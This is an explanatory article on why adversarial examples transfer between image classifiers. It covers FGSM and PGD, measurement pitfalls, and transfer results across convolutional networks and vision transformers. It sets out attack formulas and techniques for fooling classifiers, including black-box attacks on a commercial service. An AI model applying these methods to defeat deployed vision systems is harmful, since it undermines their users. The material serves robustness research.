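# Why different image networks share adversarial vulnerability: architecture, training data and decision boundaries

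## What does it mean for image networks to share an adversarial vulnerability?

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. The attacker computes the change for one network, but the altered image often fools others, including separately trained networks of a different design. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described this effect, which researchers now call transfer. Two networks share an adversarial vulnerability when changes computed on one make the other fail more often than random changes of the same size do.

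### Logits, loss and the input gradient

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of these numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights and then applies a simple non-linear function. The network outputs one score, called a logit, for each label, and the label with the largest logit is its prediction. A standard formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

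Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would respond to a change in the pixels. The result is the input gradient, which gives, for each colour value in the image, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

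The attacker must also stay within a perturbation budget, written ε, which limits how much the image may change. Most work on images uses the maximum norm (ℓ∞), so no colour value may change by more than ε. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so papers write budgets as 4/255 or 16/255, meaning four or sixteen levels. A budget in the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change to a few pixels. Budgets below are in the maximum norm unless stated otherwise.

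Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest attack that uses all this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every colour value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓL the input gradient. In their demonstration, changing each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record changed the label that GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, gave to a photograph.

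One large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any colour value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues ran the search many times from random starting points within that range. The final losses were similar, which is some evidence that a single run does not miss a much stronger attack.

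Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, so it changes the image to lower the loss for that label rather than raise the loss for the correct one.

### One step, tried on several linear classifiers

Suppose a picture of a cat has four grey pixels with values x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5). Classifier A computes a score s = w·x + b, with weights w = (2, −1, 1, −2) and offset b = 0. It labels the picture "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.3, so A correctly labels the picture "cat".

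With two labels, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), here 0.55. Its input gradient is −0.43 times the weights, or (−0.85, 0.43, −0.43, 0.85). The 0.43 is the probability that A assigns to "dog". FGSM uses only the signs of this gradient. With a budget of 0.1, the new picture is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) and the new score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.3. Classifier A now labels the picture "dog", and the loss has risen to 0.85. The score fell by 0.6, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the largest drop possible within the budget.

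Four other classifiers now receive the same altered picture. Their weights have the same sizes as A's but different signs, and their offsets give each one a starting score of 0.3.

| Classifier | Weights | Offset | Cosine with A's weights | Score before | Score after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, 1, −2) | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | dog |
| B | (2, −1, −1, −2) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | dog |
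| C | (2, −1, 1, 2) | −2.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | cat |
| D | (2, 1, 1, 2) | −2.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | cat |
| E | (−2, 1, 1, 2) | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | cat |

The cosine measures how closely the directions of two lists of weights match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and negative when they are opposed. Each network's absolute weights sum to 6, so an attacker with access to any of the five could fool it directly with a budget of 0.1. All five are equally vulnerable to direct attack, but only B shares A's vulnerability enough to fail on A's adversarial example. The attack on A makes E's correct answer more secure.

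Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general version. For small changes measured in the Euclidean norm, the rise in the other network's loss is approximately

ε × (length of that network's input gradient) × (cosine between the two networks' input gradients).

For the maximum norm, a sum over all pixels replaces the last two factors. Each pixel contributes the size of the other network's gradient there, counted as positive where the two networks' gradients agree in sign and negative where they disagree. Under either norm, the transfer rate can be high because the networks' gradients are aligned or because the receiving network has a large gradient and is easy to fool.

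Real images have far more than four pixels, and this changes what counts as good alignment. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.003, positive or negative, so a cosine of 0.05 is nearly twenty times as large as chance would give. If a direct attack needs only a twentieth of the budget to fool a network, then under the linear approximation a perturbation from another source with a cosine of 0.05 will fool it at the full budget. High dimension also makes an attack far more effective than random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the effect of random noise on a linear score averages out to zero, while the effect of a gradient-sign step grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift from random signs grows only with the square root of that number, so at 150,528 inputs the attack moves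 the score almost 400 times as far.

Deep networks are not linear, though, so the example is only a limited guide to how they behave. Many are piecewise linear, which means they act like a single linear classifier inside each small region of input space, with different weights in each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced these regions along straight lines from ordinary images. The image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the line towards the FGSM version crossed more regions than a line in a random direction did. The cosine of two gradients at the original image is therefore only a rough guide to transfer at realistic perturbation sizes.

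### Measuring transfer fairly

An attacker computes an adversarial example on one network, called the source network (many papers say "surrogate"), and then gives it to a different network, called the victim network. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define the transfer rate in the usual way as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the source network and Q is the number of those that also fool the victim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the label that the attacker chose.

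Targeted transfer, in which a second network gives the label the attacker chose, is much rarer than untargeted transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported that a second network seldom gave the target label, and *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) describes targeted success on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, as "abysmally lower" than untargeted. When targeted transfer does occur, it is better evidence that the networks share something, because a badly damaged picture may get any of a thousand wrong labels and is unlikely to get the chosen one through damage alone.

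Some published rates count every altered image, including those on which the attack failed at the source, so they are not Q/P. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) counted this way in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, which compared more than a hundred attacks on 1,000 images. Their FGSM examples, computed on the network ResNet-50 at 16/255, fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and another network, VGG-16, 54.6% of the time. So at least 54 of VGG-16's 546 errors were on images that ResNet-50 still labelled correctly. Those errors show that VGG-16 is fragile, but not that it shares a weakness with ResNet-50.

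One benchmark also counts images that the victim network misclassified before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) kept only images that every network in the comparison labelled correctly. Both drew on the same competition images, attacked ResNet-50 at 16/255 in ten steps, and tested the altered images on a Swin network. The success rate was 15.7% in the unfiltered benchmark and 6.8% in the filtered one. The step sizes differed and the trained weights may have too, so the filter may not explain the whole gap, but a gap this large is a reason not to compare rates across papers.

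The filter favours easy images. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) kept only images that seven networks all classified correctly, which left 19,025, about 38% of ImageNet's validation set. About half of these still changed label in at least one network under plain random noise or a change of contrast, within a budget of 38/255. The transfer rate between two networks could differ by up to 12.5% depending on which 1,000 images were drawn, so a gap of a few points between two victim networks means little unless both were tested on the same images.

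A measurement therefore needs a noise control, which makes random changes of the same size to the same pictures and tests them on the same victim network. Even in the four-pixel example, 3 of the 16 possible patterns of plus or minus 0.1 change classifier A's answer to "dog". *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples* made this comparison with Gaussian noise and found that the noise never produced a successful targeted example.

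Budgets matter for the same reason. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the customary budget of 16/255 is large enough to spoil the content of a picture, so many networks fail without sharing any direction. In their tests, PGD from ResNet-50 fooled three other networks 6.2% of the time on average at 16/255 and 2.8% at 4/255, and its targeted version never succeeded at either budget. The success rate of OPS, an attack designed for transfer, fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. The drop alone doesn't confirm their argument, because a smaller budget also weakens a perturbation that follows a shared direction. Only the noise control can distinguish the two cases. Attacks also differ in how much of the budget they use. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) corrects for this by running each attack to completion, then clipping every result to the same distance from the original.

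Resizing images can bias the measured transfer rate downwards. Some networks take images of 299 by 299 pixels and others 224 by 224. Resizing an adversarial example between the source and the victim blends neighbouring pixels and removes part of a fine-grained perturbation. Wang, Ge and colleagues used 224 by 224 images for every network. They also advise saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because an attacker who sends a picture can only send whole brightness levels.

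### Two broad families of network

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and applies the same weights at every position. Early layers respond to edges and spots of colour, and later layers combine these over larger areas. VGG is a plain stack of such layers. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output, which makes very deep networks trainable. Inception runs filters of several sizes side by side, and MobileNet splits the filtering into operations that need less computation, so it can run on a phone.

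A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. Its layers then use attention, which updates each patch with a weighted mix of the others, with weights that depend on the picture. In the original design, ViT, distant parts of an image can influence each other from the first layer on. Swin limits attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer, and Visformer mixes attention with convolution, so the line between transformers and convolutional networks is blurred.

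### Three explanations, and why ImageNet alone cannot separate them

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, treat the cause of adversarial examples as an open question and list several accounts of why they transfer, among them similar features, similar weights and similar decision boundaries. Three explanations matter most for comparing image networks:

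- **Common architecture.** Networks built from the same kinds of block are sensitive to the same patterns of pixels, largely whatever their training data.
- **Common data and training.** Networks trained on the same pictures in much the same way learn the same predictive patterns, including non-robust features, which a tiny perturbation can reverse.
- **Similar decision boundaries.** The surfaces in input space where the label changes lie close together in different networks, so a step across one tends to cross the other.

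Nearly all well-known image networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs with the same labels, and usually with the same loss. Because the training data doesn't vary, it can't explain why some pairs of these networks share more adversarial examples than others. The data may still cause some of the sharing common to all pairs, but comparing these networks can't show how much.

When architecture varies, the training recipe varies too. Vision transformers usually get heavier data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures) than older convolutional networks did. Networks with the same name can also be trained differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used library of ready-trained networks, now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger augmentation, and that these resist attack better than the old ones.

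Wang, Zheng and colleagues show how much training can matter when the architecture is the same. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one hardened by adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that it resists them. At 4/255, PGD examples from the ordinary network fooled the hardened one 0.4% of the time, and examples from the hardened network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Both rates partly reflect how difficult the hardened network is to fool, since even a direct attack on it worked on only 32.2% of images. About two thirds of the examples made on it therefore failed to fool the hardened network itself, and if only the successful ones are counted, their transfer rate could be as high as 17%. Still, an identical architecture does not guarantee much sharing. This pair cannot show whether a shared architecture adds to the sharing between networks with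 identical training.

Decision boundaries raise a different difficulty because they result from the architecture, the data and the training recipe together, and nobody sets them directly. Explaining transfer by similar boundaries can also be circular. If one altered picture fools two networks, both have a boundary somewhere between the original and the altered version, so calling their boundaries similar may only restate that the example transferred. The similarity explains transfer only if it also appears in an independent measurement, and the similarity itself still has to be explained. To find its cause, researchers have to train networks for the purpose, either one architecture on different datasets or different architectures on one dataset with the same recipe.

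## How often do widely used networks fail on the same inputs?

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts transfer rates between a few per cent and almost 100%, depending on the source network, the victim network, the dataset and other factors. The attack and its budget also matter a great deal, so each rate below comes with both.

### Eighteen networks in 306 pairs

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks from seven architecture families. The families were VGG, ResNet, Inception, MobileNet, AlexNet (an eight-layer network from 2012), DenseNet (in which each layer also receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block) and NASNet (whose blocks were found by automated search). Adversarial images made using each network were tested on the other 17, giving 306 ordered pairs of source and target. The images came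 from a common set of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, excluding those the source network already misclassified. When two networks took different input sizes, the researchers cropped the altered images or added a white border, because resizing weakens a perturbation.

The family pattern was clearest under iterative FGSM, which takes repeated small gradient-sign steps, much like PGD. At a budget of 0.3, examples made on a DenseNet, ResNet or VGG network fooled networks of the same family but a different depth close to 100% of the time, while rates for other families could be far lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, that budget is about 77/255, nearly five times the usual 16/255 today, and a person would easily see the change. Budgets of 0.2 and 0.1 gave the same pattern with lower rates, but even 0.1 is about 26/255, which is still above the usual budget.

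Perturbations this large probably cause some of the transfer across families simply by damaging the picture. In a separate test on 100 images, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* added Gaussian noise with a typical size of 37 brightness levels, about half of what Su and colleagues allowed. The noise alone made five well-known networks fail on 33% to 64% of the pictures. But damage doesn't explain the family pattern, because every target network received the same altered pictures, and those in the source's own family failed almost every time, whichever of the three families it was. A later comparison of 69 networks tests this pattern on a larger scale.

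Adversarial examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred much better than those made on other networks under every attack, targeted and untargeted. Transfer also depended on direction. Examples from VGG-16 readily fooled Inception-v2, but those from Inception-v2 fooled VGG-16 much less often. Su and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that all the other designs build on VGG's plain stack of convolutions.

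The cosine between two networks' gradients is the same in both directions, so gradient alignment at the original image can't explain why transfer is asymmetric. How easily the target network is fooled may explain some of the asymmetry. Across the 18 networks, smaller perturbations were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones, and the VGG networks were among the hardest to fool for their accuracy. That would make VGG networks resistant to examples made on other networks, but it would not explain why examples made on VGG fool other networks so well.

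Transfer also depended on the attack. One-step FGSM transferred best, followed by iterative FGSM, which transferred better with fewer steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack transferred worst. It searches for the smallest change that fools the source network, so its examples may lie only just past that network's decision boundary, and a different network may still classify them correctly.

Success rates against weak victims can include mistakes those networks make without any attack. The smallest MobileNet classifies only 41.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, against 71.5% for VGG-16. Even if VGG-16 is right wherever the MobileNet is right, the MobileNet fails on about two fifths of VGG-16's starting pictures before they are altered. Su and colleagues picked out 327 images that all 18 networks classify correctly, but used them to recheck the direct attacks rather than the transferred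 ones.

### One pattern for every picture

Those attacks compute a new change for each picture, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to most pictures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns from 10,000 training images. Their algorithm goes through the images in turn, and whenever the current pattern fails to change the network's answer, it finds the smallest extra change that would do so, adds it to the pattern, and trims the result back to the budget. It stops once the pattern changes a large enough share of the answers.

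A separate pattern was made for each of six ImageNet networks, with a budget of 10/255, and tested on all six. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose label changed.

| Source of the pattern | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 74.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| VGG-F | 71.8 | 93.7 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
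| VGG-16 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8 | 46.2 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

A pattern made for one network changed another's answer more often when the two networks were closely related. On average, it did so on 73% of pictures within two closely related pairs, VGG-16 with VGG-19 and CaffeNet with VGG-F, and on 49% for all other combinations of two different networks. CaffeNet is a version of AlexNet, and VGG-F, despite its name, is an eight-layer network much like AlexNet.

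Even the lowest entry, 39.2%, is far above the failure rate that noise would cause. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Gaussian noise of about the same typical size made ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 fail on only 4% to 8% of pictures. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because that test used only pictures that every network had classified correctly, and networks are less likely to fail on these when noise is added. But this difference in selection is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

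The asymmetry appears here too. VGG-16's pattern changed 63.4% of ResNet-152's answers, and ResNet-152's pattern changed 47.0% of VGG-16's. Each network's own pattern changed a similar share of its answers (84.0% for ResNet-152 and 78.3% for VGG-16), so a difference in fragility explains little of this gap.

A pattern that fools these networks on thousands of unrelated pictures can't depend on the details of any one picture, so the weak directions the networks share must be partly the same from picture to picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to correlations between different parts of the decision boundary.

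VGG is also a good source network for a very different kind of attack. *Almost for Free* (2026) alters pictures by running small convolutional filters over them, with the filters optimised on one network. It reports success as a percentage of that achieved by filters used on the network they were made for. With a typical change of about 8 brightness levels, VGG's filters scored 98% on a ResNet and 102% on an Inception network, while ResNet's filters scored only 50% on VGG and 51% on Inception. When the typical change rose to about 25 levels, ResNet's filters scored 93% on VGG and 82% on Inception.

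### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports a small, early comparison on ImageNet. It tested ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (the first Inception network) on 100 images that all five networks classified correctly. The comparison is useful because it includes noise controls and covers untargeted and targeted attacks at several limits on perturbation size.

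The main untargeted attack raised the loss over 100 steps and changed the colour values by a root mean square of about 23 levels, more than a limit of 16/255 allows. Every example fooled the network it was made on, and each of the other four networks failed on 61% to 95% of the examples. Noise of the same size fooled the five networks on 14% to 33% of pictures.

Targeted examples with changes of the same size also worked every time on the network used to make them, but no other network gave the chosen label in more than 4% of cases. Increasing the change to about 31 levels raised that maximum only to 5%.

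Untargeted attacks also transferred far less often when the change was smaller. At a typical change of only 1.2 to 1.6 levels, the attack still fooled its source network on every picture, but it fooled other networks at most 16% of the time. At this size, examples made on one ResNet fooled other ResNets more often (11.5% on average) than they fooled VGG-16 or GoogLeNet (4.7%). At 23 levels the two averages were 81% and 83%, so a large enough change seems to hide whatever extra weakness the ResNets share.

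That result seems to conflict with Su and colleagues' finding of a strong family pattern at an even larger budget. They used a different attack and different versions of the networks, and 100 pictures leave a wide margin of error, so it's hard to say which difference matters. Neither comparison separates the effect of architecture from that of the training recipe.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples* also measured how often two networks that were both fooled by an untargeted example from VGG-16 gave it the same wrong label. The share ranged from 13% for ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet to 40% for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. These figures are far above one in 999, the rate expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels. However, the true chance level is also well above one in 999, because a network that misclassifies one breed of dog will often name another breed.

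Targeted transfer became common when the attack used several source networks. The researchers built each example to fool four of the networks together and tested it on the fifth, with a typical change of about 30 levels. The fifth network gave the chosen label 38% to 46% of the time when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. When the fifth network was a ResNet, two of the four sources were also ResNets, which may be why ResNets were the easiest to fool.

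They then sent adversarial examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose architecture and training data they didn't know. Its labels differ from ImageNet's, so they judged the results by eye. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the image's true content for 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made on four networks. It gave a label close to the target for 2% of the first group and 18% of the second.

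### Convolutional networks and transformers in 2026

All the networks so far are convolutional and date from before 2018. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues adds vision transformers. It covers four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers: ViT, Swin, the partly convolutional Visformer, and PiT, which shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage. All the attacks have a budget of 16/255. Most use ResNet-50 as the source, and some designed for transformers use ViT.

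The table shows a small selection of the results, as the percentage of altered pictures that each network misclassified. MI-FGSM is iterative FGSM with momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous direction. MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high all around the altered picture. OPS combines many random transformations and perturbations when computing gradients. ATT is an attack designed for transformers.

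| Network tested | Iterative FGSM from ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 | MEF from ResNet-50 | OPS from ResNet-50 | ATT from ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| VGG-16 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 79.7 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6 | 53.4 | 94.1 | 98.6 | 76.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 91.4 | 98.7 | 63.0 |
| ViT | 7.5 | 14.5 | 68.4 | 90.6 | 100.0 |
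| PiT | 11.7 | 22.5 | 80.8 | 95.3 | 68.3 |
| Visformer | 14.4 | 26.2 | 88.7 | 97.1 | 75.0 |
| Swin | 15.7 | 28.1 | 88.3 | 96.3 | 81.6 |

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with plain iterative FGSM fooled the other convolutional networks 29% of the time on average and the transformers 12%. But Inception-v3, a convolutional network, failed only slightly more often than Swin, a transformer. The lowest rates also include images that the target network misclassified before the attack.

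A better attack closes most of the gap. OPS fooled the convolutional networks 99% of the time and the transformers 95%. For ResNet-50 and ViT, the rate rose from 7.5% to 90.6% with the same images and perturbation budget. A low transfer rate is therefore poor evidence that two networks have little in common, because the attack may have fitted its perturbation too closely to the source and missed weaknesses that the victim shares. High rates can overstate what networks have in common, because ordinary image damage can inflate them at a budget of 16/255.

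When ATT crafted its adversarial images on ViT, it fooled convolutional networks almost as often as it fooled the other three transformers, with average rates of 70% and 75%. VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, failed more often than the transformer PiT. Another attack on ViT, the Architecture-oriented Transferable Attacking framework, fooled VGG-16 87.0% of the time but Swin, also a transformer, only 8.4%.

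Attacks also transfer better to transformers when they are built on several convolutional networks instead of one. MI-FGSM run on all four convolutional networks at once fooled ViT 32.2% of the time and Visformer 67.5%, more than twice its success rates when run on ResNet-50 alone.

Attacks that aim for a chosen label used to transfer rarely between networks, but the best ones now often do. L2T ("learn to transform") picks a new combination of image transformations at each step. Images crafted on ResNet-50 with 300 steps of L2T made VGG-16 give the chosen label 80.5% of the time, Swin 84.3%, Visformer 93.6% and ViT 41.5%. A simpler method that only raises the target label's logit had success rates of 22.8% on VGG-16 and 2.4% on ViT.

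Damaging the image would seldom be enough to produce the chosen label, so the networks must respond to something in common. They may share fragile patterns that people don't notice. Or 300 steps at 16/255 may be enough to draw faint but real traces of the target object, which any competent classifier would detect. The success rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Attacking several source networks together, the older remedy for poor transfer, did little here. After a basic targeted attack on all four convolutional networks, every transformer gave the chosen label on fewer than 1% of pictures.

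Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that many papers had compared new attacks unfairly. Some researchers left out strong earlier methods. Under identical settings, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM had average success rates of 36.3% and 39.9% across the eight networks and five defences, while the older VMI-FGSM reached 52.7%. Other researchers compared attacks that transform the picture with usually weaker attacks that only refine the gradient steps. Many recent methods compute gradients on many copies of each picture, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend comparing attacks of the same type and reporting how much computation each one uses.

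These problems also affect comparisons between networks. If one paper reports that ResNet-50 and ViT share few adversarial examples and another reports that they share most, the papers may have used attacks of different strength. The benchmark removes that difference, but it was designed to rank attacks. With only one or two source networks per attack, it can't show which pairs of networks transfer adversarial examples to each other most often.

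### Photographs that nobody altered

Networks also fail together on ordinary photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. The set is adversarial because of this selection, whereas adversarial examples in the usual sense are altered images.

The researchers chose 200 ImageNet labels that a network shouldn't easily confuse and downloaded matching photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture and discarded the picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They limited each type of confusion to 15 pictures so that no single mistake would dominate, then hand-picked clear photographs with a single subject. For dragonflies, they began with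 81,413 pictures. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those by hand.

ResNet-50 scores close to zero on ImageNet-A because the set was built from pictures it got wrong. DenseNet-121 played no part in the selection, yet it got only about 2% right, when guessing among the 200 labels would give 0.5%. On ordinary ImageNet pictures with the same 200 labels, such networks usually score 90% or more. If DenseNet-121's errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it should have scored near that level on ImageNet-A too. People can still recognise the pictures, with an estimated accuracy of about 90%.

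Hendrycks and colleagues found that these photographs fooled every network family they tested, and contrast them with pixel-level adversarial examples, which mostly transferred within a family in Su and colleagues' comparison. Many of the errors seem to come from associations learned from ImageNet, where each label goes with a whole picture and not just with the object in it. For instance, networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. But the photographs also come from different websites than ImageNet's and show less tidy scenes, so some of the shared failure may reflect unfamiliar images.

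In the 2019 experiments, ten times more training data raised accuracy by less than 10%. Networks trained on much larger datasets have since done far better on ImageNet-A. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images, scored about 77% in 2021, and Google's CoCa, trained on billions of images, reached about 90% in 2022. So not all image networks share the failures common to DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. CLIP and CoCa also differ from the older networks in size, architecture and training objective, so their scores don't show that data alone made the difference.

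### Agreement on easy and impossible pictures

ImageNet-A consists of one network's failures, so it can't show how often two networks agree in general. For that, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It looks only at whether each answer is right or wrong, and corrects for agreement by chance. If two networks have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of pictures:

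expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the two networks agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. Two networks that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 87%, κ is about 0.7.

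Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks and to human volunteers, using line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On all three sets, the networks agreed with one another more than the people did. κ between networks and people was close to zero on two of the sets. The researchers point out that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to work in the same way.

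In a later, more controlled study, *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained a standard ResNet-18 on ImageNet and then trained further networks, usually changing one thing at a time: the starting weights, the order of the pictures, the optimiser, the batch size, the learning rate or the architecture. Agreement, measured by κ, was around 0.7 whatever they changed. Replacing ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121 reduced agreement no more than allowing the graphics card's small random variations. Two networks trained on non-overlapping halves of ImageNet agreed about as much as the rest, which rules out shared individual pictures as the cause. Shared kinds of picture could still be the cause, because both halves come from one collection with one labelling procedure.

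The agreement comes mostly from pictures that are either very easy or very hard. Thirteen ResNet-18 variants all classified 48.2% of validation pictures correctly and all misclassified 14.3%. If every picture were equally difficult and the errors were independent, all 13 would be right on less than 1% of pictures and would almost never all be wrong. Meding and colleagues then tested 11 networks chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, CLIP, an adversarially trained network, and one that looks only at small patches of the picture. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of pictures, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%.

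When the researchers removed these "trivial" and "impossible" pictures, κ dropped sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They conclude that the extreme pictures mask real differences between networks. They are probably right, but the test exaggerates the differences, because removing pictures on which all the networks agree automatically removes agreement. With two networks, only disagreements would remain. With 11 or 13, the effect is weaker but still lowers κ.

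Networks can agree this way without sharing a hidden weakness. Meding and colleagues also made a dataset of pure noise, in which the classes differ only in how much the pixels vary. Networks trained on it agreed strongly too, because some classes are harder to tell apart than others.

People can often see what makes a photograph hard for networks. Nine volunteers looked at pairs of pictures, one trivial and one impossible, and correctly picked the one that was easier for networks 81% of the time. Impossible pictures more often contained several kinds of object, had no clear main subject or showed things from an odd angle. A small adversarial perturbation introduces none of these features, so two networks could fail on nearly all the same photographs and still be vulnerable to different perturbations.

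## Do networks of similar architecture share more of their vulnerability?

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how well adversarial perturbations transfer between all 2,346 pairs of 69 ImageNet networks. Networks of similar design mostly shared more of their adversarial examples than networks of different design. This is the best evidence for the architectural explanation, but the networks also differ in how they were trained.

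### A similarity score for 69 networks

Hwang and colleagues took the networks from PyTorch Image Models, a public library of trained networks. They kept those that label 79% to 83% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, so that large gaps in accuracy wouldn't distort the results. They left out networks trained on extra data or by distillation, which means learning to copy another network's outputs. They attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, using 5,000 validation pictures.

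For each pair of networks, A and B, they took the pictures that both label correctly and made two adversarial versions of each, one on A and one on B. They then tried A's examples on B and B's examples on A. Their score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), is

SAT(A, B) = log( max{ εₛ, 100 × (m + k) / 2n } )

Here n is the number of pictures, m is the number of A's examples that B mislabels, k is the number of B's examples that A mislabels, and εₛ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. SAT is the natural logarithm of the average of the two transfer rates, expressed as a percentage. If n is 4,000, B mislabels 1,000 of A's examples, and A mislabels 600 of B's, then the two rates are 25% and 15%, their average is 20%, and SAT is log 20, or about 3.0. The highest possible score is log 100, or about 4.6.

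Averaging the two directions hides any asymmetry between them, which can be large. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) attacked six ImageNet networks with iterative FGSM at 15/255. Examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. SAT would give this pair 3.6, the same as a pair with a 37% rate in both directions.

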